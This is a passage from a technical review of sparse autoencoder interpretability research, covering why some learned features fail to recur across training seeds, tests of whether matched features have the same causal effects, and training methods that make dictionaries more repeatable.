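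Some unstable features were interpretable. About 1,000 unstable features had explanations with a detection score (the accuracy of predicting which passages activate the feature) above 0.7. But perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features.

### What happens without unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much each group matters by setting the activations of randomly chosen features to zero and putting the reconstruction back into GPT-2. In separate tests, they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, which amounts to about 1.6 times as many activations given the average firing rates. Removing the unstable features still barely changed the explained variance and only modestly increased the model's prediction loss, while removing the stable ones did far more damage. They also ran a version that rescaled each reconstruction to its original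 length, to check whether the damage came merely from shortening the vector.

Delisle and Tan's tiles rarely recur, but removing them does great damage. They make up only about 1% of live latents, so a typical unstable feature can still have little effect.

If stable features contribute most of an SAE's reconstruction, it should be possible to build a good dictionary from them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, keeping a feature only if its cosine similarity with every feature already in the pool was below 0.7. They estimated how often each pooled feature recurred, initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most likely to recur, and trained it briefly on about two million tokens. This SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. An SAE initialized with the features least likely to recur did worse than a randomly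 initialized one given the same brief training.

The pooled dictionary was also competitive on other tests. The mean score of its automatic explanations rose from 0.82 to 0.85, and its accuracy at detecting concepts with a single latent rose from 0.66 to 0.67. It did slightly worse on two tests of whether editing a few latents changes only the intended concept. So a dictionary can be more stable without reconstructing less well, at least if one trains several SAEs first. But during the brief training, some features drifted towards directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can help with reconstruction and are not merely random.

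### A shared subspace for unstable features

The directions of unstable features also show some order when one looks at them together. Gerasimov and colleagues put the decoder directions of a group of features into a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the group extends along each of a series of perpendicular axes. Dividing each singular value by their total gives a share pₖ, and the *effective rank* is

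ER = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions. In samples of equal size, the effective rank was about 620 for stable features, 500 for unstable ones, and 450 for features that recurred in at most 1% of the other SAEs. Unstable features therefore occupy a smaller part of the space, though 450 is still more than half of the 768 dimensions.

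The next test was whether different seeds use the *same* part. Gerasimov and colleagues took the *r* strongest axes of the unstable features in SAE a and projected the unstable features of SAE b onto them. They then calculated

share captured = ‖PₐX_b‖² / ‖X_b‖²

where Pₐ is the projection and X_b is the matrix of SAE b's unstable directions. If the axes had nothing to do with these directions, the expected share would be r/768. In fact, the axes from one SAE captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable features as that SAE's own axes did. The individual directions rarely came back, but the subspace did.

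A second test makes it less likely that this agreement arises just because GPT-2's activations vary more along some axes than others, which would affect all decoder directions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to tell unstable features from all others using only their decoder directions. It worked almost as well on other seeds as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score (which balances false alarms against missed cases) of about 0.7. Labelling every feature as unstable would score about 0.2. Unstable features thus lie in a region that is recognisable across runs and differs from where the other features lie.

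To test whether a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made synthetic data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. The first 80 features pointed in generic directions, and the last 20 all lay in the same plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, with reappearance probabilities close to 1. They recovered the last 20 poorly, with reappearance probabilities of only about 0.25.

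The theory of unique dictionaries explains why some features do not return. Many different sets of directions in a plane can produce the same points, which is called basis ambiguity. For example, three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can produce every point in the plane with nonnegative activations, and rotating all three by the same angle gives another dictionary that works just as well.

But rotation within the plane can't fully explain the result. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so a latent in the plane would match one of three evenly spaced latents about three times in four. The much lower rate of 0.25 suggests that many of the latents also pointed partly out of the plane. In hundreds of dimensions, rotated directions can easily have cosines below 0.7. Even in the four-dimensional example with frequency adverbs, no cosine exceeded 0.5.

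The SAE's reconstruction errors contained information about the missing features. Suppose an input contains several features that the SAE has learned correctly and one feature *g* from the plane, which it represents with a wrong direction *ĝ*. The reconstruction error is then roughly *g* − *ĝ*, so adding *ĝ* gives roughly *g*. Gerasimov and colleagues did this for inputs with exactly one active unstable latent, clustered the results and replaced the unstable directions with the cluster centres. The new directions were much closer to the true ones. The method is not yet practical because it requires knowing how many features are in the plane. Retraining the encoder with the corrected directions fixed also did not improve explained variance.

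In the synthetic model, placing features in a small shared subspace is enough to make them unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way. Unstable features in a stable subspace could also arise when SAEs cover a curved surface with different sets of latents, as Bhalla and colleagues describe. Other features might be unstable because the dictionary has room for only some of the rare ones.

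Some explanations of unstable features fit basis ambiguity well. One describes words starting with "Rum", "mist" or "of", which have little in common. A latent could respond to such a mixture if GPT-2 represents spelling in a shared subspace and the latent points in an arbitrary direction within it, but this is a guess.

Stable features might also match only because any SAE will have *some* direction nearby in a shared subspace. Lim and colleagues' check of activations is evidence against this, but basis ambiguity could still explain the unstable features.

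### A network that has learned nothing

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, leaving most features unstable over a wide range of matching thresholds. The automatic explanations could still achieve high detection scores, so a researcher who looked only at those scores might not have noticed that the network was untrained.

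In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues had already found this problem with automatic explanations. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced each weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance, and trained TopK SAEs on both versions of each model. A language model then explained 100 latents from each SAE and used the explanations to judge which tokens activate them. The scores for the trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models.

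In a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every *occurrence* of a token, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that random networks do so well because a token such as "papers" always enters the network as the same vector, so its activations have something in common and an SAE can learn a latent for it. If the input is a sparse combination *x* = D*z*, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives W*x* = (WD)*z*, which has the same sparse code *z* with different directions. In toy experiments, random networks with nonlinear layers even seemed to make their inputs sparser.

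Many latents from the random networks responded to single tokens, such as "tasks" or "small". One fired on "Stark" in both "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". Latents responded to more varied tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average explanation scores can fail to reveal what more SAEs learn from trained models.

The collapse in stability is somewhat surprising for single-token latents, since the same tokens are available to every SAE. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, three times the number of latents in the SAE, so each run may learn a different subset of tokens. If so, a feature can be unstable even though it corresponds to something real in the input.

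Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". Stability worked as a null check in their experiments and explanation scores did not, although they tested only one architecture. Using stability to filter individual features is riskier, because the same error can appear in every run and an unstable feature may still reflect something the model represents.

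### Rare but important concepts

The concepts that matter most for safety may be rare in ordinary text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) argues that ordinary SAEs essentially miss many rare concepts. It proposes SAEs specialised for particular subjects and mentions detecting deception as one use. Song and colleagues list the consistency of less frequent but potentially critical features as an open problem.

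The masking test can't show that such features are unimportant. Suppose a feature fires once in ten million tokens, and removing it increases the prediction loss on that token by 1, which is a large effect. The average loss over ordinary text would rise by only 0.0000001, which is too small to notice whether or not the feature is stable.

Unstable features are not necessarily rare. In GPT-2 they fired on an average of 1,800 tokens per million, whereas most of Song and colleagues' latents for Pythia fired on fewer than 1,200 per million. A very rare concept might have no latent in any of the 96 SAEs, in which case it would not appear among the unstable features.

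In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect this. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, with only a few active at a time. Under further conditions on sparsity and on how features occur together, they prove that larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most prevalent. They tested this on two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 latents.

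On this theory, an SAE will learn a rare concept only if its dictionary is large enough. Prevalence depends on the training text, so one could also train on text in which the concept is common. But building a dictionary from the most stable features could discard a rare concept that appeared in only a few training runs.

A more direct test would be to collect labelled examples of a rare concept and count how many of the SAEs have a latent that detects it. Gerasimov and colleagues started from the latents instead, so their results do not show how often SAEs miss a given concept.

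## Whether matched features do the same thing

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features harms GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Stable features therefore matter as a group. But a stable feature and its match in another SAE might still have different effects, because the matching rule compares only their decoder directions.

### How a close match can mislead

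Researchers ablate a latent by subtracting its activation times its decoder direction from the model's activations, then running the later layers on the result. Two latents with the same decoder direction can therefore have different effects if they are active on different inputs or with different strengths.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found latents that match a feature's direction but never fire when the feature is present. Bal compared latents with known features, not with latents from another seed. A toy network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and kept 22 of them. In a degraded SAE trained on this network, each of the 22 features had a latent with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. For 17 of them, the latent never fired when the feature was present, and some of these latents had cosines close to 1. In a well-trained SAE, this happened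 for only two of the 22. On GPT-2, seven of 83 hand-written concepts had a close match in a published SAE, and one of those seven latents failed in the same way.

A matched latent can fail to detect a feature if the matching ignores the sign of the cosine. The toy network stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions along one line. A latent for one member of a pair then counts as a match for the other, but can't fire for it because activations are never negative. Adding or subtracting the latent's direction by hand still changes the second feature, so a researcher could steer a feature with a latent that doesn't detect it. Matching by signed cosine would avoid this error. Bal found that in degraded TopK SAEs, a latent with the right direction can also fail to fire because its activation isn't among the *k* largest.

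### Ablating a feature and its match

Li compared effects across SAE seeds in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Both have twelve layers and produce a vector for each small patch of an image. Li trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty for each of three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size. Li then drew 128 latents from every SAE and used Hungarian matching on the decoder directions to find their partners in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per combination.

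Let δ be the change in the encoder's final output when Li ablates the first latent, and δ′ the change when Li ablates its partner instead. The *output error* is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over 500 images that neither SAE saw in training. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, a bound that Li fixed in advance. The difference between the two changes is then at most half as large as the first change. A partner with no effect gives an error of 1, and a partner with exactly half the right effect gives 0.25 and just passes. The size of the effect counts as well as its direction. A partner with twice the right effect has an output error of 1, although its causal similarity as Suvorikova and colleagues define it, which is a cosine, would be perfect.

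| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active latents per patch | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong matches (both cosines above 0.7) | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Strong matches that fail | 208 | 281 | 226 |
| Latents that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

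Almost no pairs passed in the controls. When Li matched latents into SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random throughout training, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. With SAEs trained on random vectors that had the same covariance as the real activations, one of 2,560 pairs passed at DINOv2's layer 11 and none at SigLIP's. Li did not run this control at layer 6. In a third control, Li kept the trained SAEs but gave each latent another latent's partner, and none of 4,608 pairs passed.

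The bound affects the pass rates only moderately. With a bound of 0.1, the lowest rate falls from 12% to 7.5% and the highest from 70% to 61%. With a bound of 0.5, they rise to 16% and 75%.

Li had developed the test on a fourth setting, DINOv2's layer 11 with 6,144 latents, where 40.5% of pairs passed. Each of the other three differs from it in one way. Switching to SigLIP hardly changed the pass rate, halving the dictionary raised it to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. The higher rate with a smaller dictionary fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries overlap more. The drop at layer 6 is harder to interpret because those SAEs also had far more active latents, which was associated with lower stability in other experiments.

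Most of the pairs that failed at layer 6 were not close matches. In all three settings, every pair that passed was a strong match, meaning that its decoder and encoder cosines both exceeded 0.7. But 208 of the 512 strong matches at layer 6 also failed. Paulo and Belrose count shared features by a similar rule, so such a count could include many pairs whose features have different effects.

Some latents passed far more consistently than others. At layer 6, 50 of the 640 latents passed with their partners in all four other SAEs. If every pair had an independent 12% chance of passing, the expected number would be less than one. As with directions, some effects recur reliably and others hardly ever do.

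A latent might also fail because the second SAE splits it into several. Li tested this by replacing the partner with a group of up to eight latents from the second SAE, added one at a time. These groups passed almost exactly as often as single partners. A weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents did slightly better, with 345, 1,104 and 1,852 passes in the three settings. However, it passed for at most 11 of the weak matches in any setting, so splitting explains few of the failures. This also suggests that a shared subspace is not enough to reproduce an effect, since a fixed combination of latents must also be active at the right places.

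### Predicting the effect at the edited layer

Running the later layers for every ablation is slow. At DINOv2's layer 6 it took about 1.1 seconds per pair, so Li looked for faster ways to predict which pairs would pass.

The first is a *cosine rule*, which predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Li fitted these thresholds on the fourth setting. The second is a *layer rule*, which applies the output-error formula at the edited layer. It compares the vectors the two latents add there, without running later layers.

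Suppose that on one patch the first latent adds *zd* and its partner adds *z′d′*, where *d* and *d′* have length 1 and *c* is the cosine between them. The squared distance between the two additions is

‖z′d′ − zd‖² = z² + z′² − 2zz′c

To get the layer error, one sums this over all patches and divides by Σz². The first term becomes 1. The second becomes r², where

r = √(Σz′² / Σz²)

measures how strongly the partner is active relative to the first latent. For the third term, let ρ be the cosine between the two lists of activations, which Li calls the *code cosine*:

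ρ = Σzz′ / √(Σz² · Σz′²)

Then Σzz′ / Σz² = rρ, and the result is

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Suppose the first latent is active with strength 1 on four patches that show a dog. Its partner is active with strength 1 on two of these and on two patches of grass, and the decoder cosine is 0.95. Then r = 1 and ρ = 2/4 = 0.5, so the layer error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 1.05. Ablating the partner is therefore slightly worse than making no edit, which would give an error of 1. If both latents were active on the same four patches, the error would be 0.10.

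For given values of *c* and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires cρ to be at least √0.75 ≈ 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of exactly 0.7, the usual threshold for a shared feature, has a layer error of at least 0.51 even if its activations match perfectly. Some strong matches may therefore fail because Li's test is stricter than the usual matching rule, even if their latents fire at the same times.

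Both rules predict the outcome well. In the order of the table, the cosine rule was wrong on 57, 66 and 86 of the 2,560 pairs, mostly because it rejected pairs that passed. The layer rule, which predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25, was wrong on 34, 23 and 34. Li added the layer rule after seeing the main results, which could have biased the comparison in its favor, but it also beat the cosine rule on 500 new images and on a new sample of latents.

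Agreement at the edited layer does not guarantee agreement at the output. One pair at DINOv2's layer 11 had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on images not used to select it. Wrongly accepting such a pair is more harmful than wrongly rejecting a good one, which only loses a usable match, because a researcher who trusted the prediction would make an edit with a different effect. Li therefore suggests screening pairs by layer error and running the full test where the final effect matters.

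The prediction may also get worse when more layers follow the edit, and many language models have dozens of layers. The rank correlation between layer error and output error was 0.98 in the two settings where only one layer followed the edit, but 0.86 at layer 6, where six followed.

### Similar effects from different dictionaries

*PhysSAE* reports causal findings that repeat even though the dictionaries differ. The study covers six physics equations, with three networks trained to solve each equation and three SAEs trained on each network. Latents matched between SAE seeds had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.35, and 1–2% exceeded 0.7. This agreement is weak, because the SAEs have 512 latents in 128 dimensions, where the best match between random directions would typically be about 0.25.

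For each physical quantity, such as the gradient of the solution to the heat equation, the study picked the latent whose activations tracked it best. It then ablated this latent and measured the smallest share of the space-time grid that contained 80% of the resulting change. For four of the six equations, the standard deviation of this share across networks was below 0.05. *PhysSAE* concludes that the localised effects are a property of the network's representation rather than of any particular dictionary.

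The measurements are only weak evidence that matched features do the same thing. The repeated runs varied the seed of the *network*, and the published algorithm uses only the first of the three SAEs for the ablations. The score also measures how concentrated an effect is but not where it occurs, so two latents that change opposite corners of the grid could have the same score.

Low decoder cosines are also less informative about effects in these networks than in Li's encoders. The final step is linear, and for five of the six equations the output is a single number. For those five, ablating a latent changes the output by its activation times a constant, and the decoder direction affects only that constant. Two latents with perpendicular directions can therefore have effects of the same shape if they are active at the same points. Li's encoders output a vector for every patch, and no weak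 match passed there.

### The gap in language models

Li tested two vision encoders, removing one latent at a time. The results don't show whether matched latents also have the same effect when amplified or when several are edited at once. Li also tried to test whether latents that pass keep their meaning, by naming each after the kind of object it responds to. This failed because over 90% of the latents could not be named from the available image labels.

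The main missing test is a large-scale equivalent for language models. Most existing evidence concerns when latents fire. Lim and colleagues found that matched latents in Pythia were active on the same tokens, and Suvorikova and colleagues also used activations to compare across seeds in GPT-2, Pythia 160M and two smaller models. Delisle and Tan did transfer edits from one seed to another with equal success, but only for the choice between "is" and "are".

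Two other projects include causal checks. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous submission to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders* (2026). They say it compares matching methods, including cosine similarity and optimal transport, and judges the matches by ablation effects and substitution tests, but they don't report its results. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists a causal control among its checks on whether decoders recur across seeds.

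A version of Li's test for language models would also have to specify which changes in the output matter. For example, Bricken and colleagues' two latents for the journal abbreviation could pass a test based on the correct next token but fail one that weights every token equally.

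## Methods that make dictionaries more repeatable

Higher agreement between dictionaries is useful only if the runs start from different weights and the dictionaries also pass some other test, such as reconstructing the activations, recovering known features or predicting the effects of editing the model. Without these conditions, dictionaries can agree perfectly and reveal nothing about the network. For example, if every run drew its decoder directions at random from the same fixed seed and never trained them, the dictionaries would be identical, with a mean matched cosine of 1.

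### Tying the directions to data

An SAE's decoder directions can normally point anywhere. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of activation vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. This confines the dictionary to the region the data occupy (their convex hull), so two runs can't produce different directions far from any data.

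Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors is impractical, so Fel and colleagues group the vectors into 32,000 clusters and use only the cluster centres. Their relaxed version also allows small departures from the averages:

D = WC + Λ

Each row of C is a cluster centre, each row of W contains the weights for one latent, and each row of Λ is a correction of length at most δ. Each row of D is a decoder direction.

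Fel and colleagues trained SAEs with 2,000 latents on the image model DINOv2, using four seeds. The mean matched cosine between seeds was 0.54 for TopK SAEs and 0.93 for relaxed archetypal SAEs, and both explained about 89% of the variance. An older method, convex nonnegative matrix factorisation, also scored 0.93 but explained only 55% of the variance, so agreement between seeds alone would not have shown that its dictionary was worse.

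Fel and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries contained directions known to matter. An image classifier's final layer has one direction for each class, and they found the decoder direction closest to each. With 32,000 latents, the average similarity on the classifier ConvNeXt was 0.17 for TopK and 0.56 for the best archetypal setting, although with 512 latents the same setting did worse than TopK. In a second test, each image was a collage of four objects, and the SAE had one latent for each kind of object. On DINOv2, the best latent for an object correctly indicated whether it was present 81% of the time for TopK and 94% for relaxed archetypal SAEs. This gap is larger than it sounds because any given object is absent from most collages, so a latent that never fired would already be right 56–80% of the time, depending on the number of kinds of object.

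However, a simpler explanation for the agreement between archetypal SAEs is that they start with the same decoder directions, even when their seeds differ. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that all the runs use the same cluster centres and that W initially assigns one centre to each latent. TopK runs with different seeds start with different directions. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs that start with different directions become more similar during training.

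To test for stabilization, they started archetypal SAEs from random weights. On layer 6 of Pythia 160M, the mean cosine between nearest neighbours in two runs began at about 0.12, close to chance, and rose to 0.65 after 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs it rose to 0.83, so the constraint slowed convergence. They then separated the effect of the constraint from the effect of the shared start. The table gives the mean matched cosine between two runs and the explained variance.

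| | DINOv2: agreement | DINOv2: variance | Pythia: agreement | Pythia: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 57% | 0.80 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 54% | 0.83 | 76% |
| TopK, same shared start | 0.93 | 57% | 0.89 | 91% |

In these experiments, the whole gain in agreement comes from the shared start. The constraint reduces that gain and makes reconstruction much worse on Pythia.

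A second criticism is that the metric can make unrelated cluster centres look similar. Cosines measure angles from the origin, so if all activations share a large common component, the centres share it too, and any two of them will have a high cosine. The average cosine between centres was 0.30 on DINOv2 and 0.36 on Pythia, and it fell to about zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would have removed the common component, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. This dispute does not affect the table above, because the experiments behind it subtracted the mean.

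The critique by Brzozowski and Chung covers only images of a single class (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, without any tuning of the settings. They also did not repeat the tests with known features, and those tests remain the best evidence for archetypal SAEs. Cluster centres alone don't explain the collage result, since plain k-means clustering scored only 77%, but a TopK SAE that started from those centres might do as well as an archetypal one. A shared starting point can still be useful, for example to keep labels valid after retraining, but the resulting agreement is not evidence that the features are real.

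Archetypal SAEs have also been hard to use elsewhere. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions with them on text, and *Beyond SAEs* leaves them out of its comparison because none of the settings tried gave stable results.

### Replacing or constraining the encoder

Because a one-step encoder can pick the wrong latents, the method in *Beyond SAEs*, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. It repeats three steps for each batch of activation vectors:

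1. With the dictionary fixed, search for the nonnegative latent activations that best reconstruct each vector, with an L1 penalty to keep most of them at zero.
2. Keep the latents that this search selected, but recompute their strengths without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small.
3. Update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, with a penalty on latents that are active together and point in very similar directions.

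The study compared ConSDL with six SAE types on CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 and Pythia 160M, using three dictionary sizes, three levels of sparsity and three seeds. ConSDL's mean matched cosine was 0.11 higher than TopK's in all four models (0.85 versus 0.74 on Pythia, for example). The correlation between matched latents' activations was 0.08 to 0.10 higher, and reconstruction quality was similar. The main drawback is speed, since training takes eight to ten times as long as for a TopK SAE, and computing the activations afterwards takes about 20 times as long.

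An ablation with 12,288 latents on Pythia shows why all three steps are necessary. With the search alone, 9,767 latents were dead and agreement was 0.29. Recomputing the strengths left no dead latents and raised agreement to 0.84, but 3,191 latents were near-duplicates of others. The similarity penalty removed the duplicates but lowered agreement to 0.81.

The dictionary with the lower score is arguably better, because duplicates inflate agreement. If two runs both contain fifty copies of a direction that is easy to find, those copies count as fifty excellent matches. Removing duplicates from the dictionary trained without the penalty lowered its agreement to 0.79.

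ConSDL's features still depend on the size of the dictionary. In CLIP, one latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six latents in a dictionary four times as large, which represented details such as fur, tails and muzzles. Across the four models, 45–55% of the repeatable latents in the small dictionaries had at least two counterparts in the large ones. So a dictionary can be repeatable across seeds without being canonical as Leask and colleagues define the term.

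The matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) selects latents one at a time. It picks the latent that best fits the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. It is meant to find hierarchical features rather than to make dictionaries repeatable, but *Beyond SAEs* includes it as a baseline. Its directions agreed almost as well as ConSDL's, though about a quarter of its latents were dead or duplicates, and the activations of matched latents agreed much less.

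Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, keep the ordinary encoder but link each encoder row *e* to its decoder direction *d* by requiring e · d = 1. If a latent adds *ad* to the reconstruction, its own encoder row then reads that contribution as exactly *a*. To enforce this, they let training adjust a free vector *v* and compute the encoder row from it:

e = v + ((1 − v · d) / ‖d‖²) d

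In ordinary SAEs, many latents have e · d close to zero, which Brzozowski and Chung suspect is an artefact of training. In SAEs with 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the constraint improved agreement between seeds throughout training. It also improved reconstruction, and in ReLU SAEs with 4,000 latents it reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to almost none. Some of the gain in agreement may come from fewer dead latents, which tend to match poorly. Brzozowski and Chung have a method that competes with archetypal SAEs, which they criticise, but their ablation is simple enough for others to check.

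### Changing the training objective

Nelson and colleagues also allowed negative activations in SAEs for real models. On Pythia 160M, this raised the mean matched cosine from 0.81 to 0.87 and the overlap between the sets of active latents from 40% to 63%, but increased the reconstruction error by 7%. On DINOv2, the cosine rose only from 0.84 to 0.86, the overlap stayed at 52%, and the error increased by 8%.

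They also added a penalty on similar directions among latents that are likely to be active together. For a set S of such latents, it is

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different latents in S. The penalty is zero if the directions are perpendicular, and 0.36 for two latents with a cosine of 0.6. The aim is to make it clearer which latents should be active, and the results were mixed. Adding the penalty raised the overlap of active latents on DINOv2 to 58% but lowered it on Pythia to 53%, and in both models the directions agreed slightly less than without it.

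Allowing negative activations also made the SAEs less useful for correcting a classifier that has learned to rely on gender when predicting a person's profession. The experimenter tries to correct the classifier by switching off the latents for gender. The score fell from 0.38 with ordinary TopK to 0.33 with negative activations, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.35. Nelson and colleagues found that agreement also depends heavily on other details of training, such as starting the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder. They kept these details the same for every SAE, so their comparison doesn't show how much each one contributes.

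A simpler penalty, on the size of the SAE's weights, shrinks latents to zero if they contribute too little to the reconstruction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tested this on TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents for Pythia 70M. The penalty raised the share of live latents that met a strict matching rule from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents died, leaving 1,699 in the SAE with 40 active latents per token. The number of shared features therefore only rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

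The unregularized baseline was also unusually low. Fewer than 10% of its latents had a match by decoder cosine alone, whereas Lim and colleagues found 64% of features stable in other SAEs for the same model. The penalty may help mainly by producing a better dictionary size, as the study also suggests. Training a smaller SAE without the penalty would test this.

The same study tried to steer the model by adding a latent's direction while it generated text. A language model judged whether the output had moved towards the concept in the latent's description. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it. These rates exclude latents without a valid description, of which there were 115 among the 300 sampled with the penalty and none among those sampled without it. If they are counted as failures, the 13.0% falls to 8.0%, so most of the apparent improvement depends on excluding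 them.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) introduces ordered SAEs, which give every latent a fixed place in an order. During training, the SAE reconstructs inputs using only its first ℓ latents, for many different values of ℓ. Every reconstruction uses the first latent but few use the last, so the most useful features tend to come first. Matryoshka SAEs work in the same way but use only a few values of ℓ. Matching rules ignore the order of latents, so a fixed order can raise agreement only by changing which features the SAE learns.

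On synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, ordering the latents raised agreement between seeds from 0.57 for TopK to 0.66, and agreement with the true features from 0.48 to 0.81. The results on Gemma 2 2B were weaker. The first thousand or so latents agreed better between seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the dictionary as a whole agreed less, and reconstruction was slightly worse. Song and colleagues had already found Matryoshka SAEs to be much less repeatable than TopK on Gemma, so they are a weak baseline.

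The method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) controls how often latents fire. It divides them into groups with different target frequencies and adjusts each latent's offset every 50 training steps, for example lowering it if the latent fires too often. Each group then mostly learns features that occur about as often as its target frequency. This reserves some latents for rare features, which ordinary SAEs learn least consistently. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the method improves consistency.

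Gerasimov and colleagues themselves tried changing how reconstruction errors count. The usual loss is the squared length of the error *r*. They replaced it with

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and λ is a small constant. At α = 0 this is the usual loss. At α = 1 it divides the squared error along each main axis by roughly the variance there, so an error of 10 along an axis with variance 100 counts the same as an error of 1 along an axis with variance 1. They expected this to help because unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and may lie along axes that the usual loss neglects. Raising α did reduce the share of unstable features, but explained variance fell substantially.

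### Other training data and combined runs

FaithfulSAE, a method by Cho and colleagues (2025), trains SAEs on text that the model generated itself. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, text from outside sources may partly differ from what the model was trained on, and SAEs trained on the model's own text agree better between seeds. Generated text may also be less varied, which could make agreement easier to reach. Testing all the SAEs on the same outside text would show whether those that agree better also perform worse on it.

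Gadgil and colleagues (2025) combine several SAEs into one. In bagging, they put the latents of independently trained SAEs into a single large dictionary. In boosting, each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed. A bagged dictionary depends less on any one seed but can contain many copies of a common feature. Gerasimov and colleagues remove near-duplicates from their pooled dictionary to avoid this.

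Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) train SAEs in parallel and push them towards similar features. According to *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, they reason that features found in several runs are more likely to be genuine. But this reasoning assumes that the runs are independent, and SAEs trained to agree are not. A fairer test would train two such groups separately and compare one SAE from each.

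Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) use repeated distillation, retraining an SAE in cycles and carrying the most useful encoder directions over unchanged after each one. A core of 197 features out of about 65,000 survived. The method may identify useful features, but because each cycle inherits their directions, their survival doesn't show that training from a new random start would find them again.

### Comparing the remedies

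*Beyond SAEs* has the broadest comparison under equal conditions. The table gives averages over its four models, three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. A latent counts as usable if it is neither dead nor a duplicate.

| Method | Mean matched cosine | Activation correlation | Usable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Negative activations with similarity penalty (Nelson and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.43 | 98% |
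| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 | 94% |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% |

Several of the other figures don't belong in this table because archetypal SAEs had a shared start, the study of weight regularization counted matches among live latents, and Brzozowski and Chung averaged nearest neighbours for aligned training. The table also slightly overstates the results for ReLU and ConSDL, because the study chose their sparsity penalties to give the best combination of agreement and usable latents. However, several other ConSDL settings also beat the best baseline in a check on CLIP.

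The low activation correlation for Nelson and colleagues' method is surprising, since they found its active latents more consistent than TopK's. The two studies used different measures, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement.

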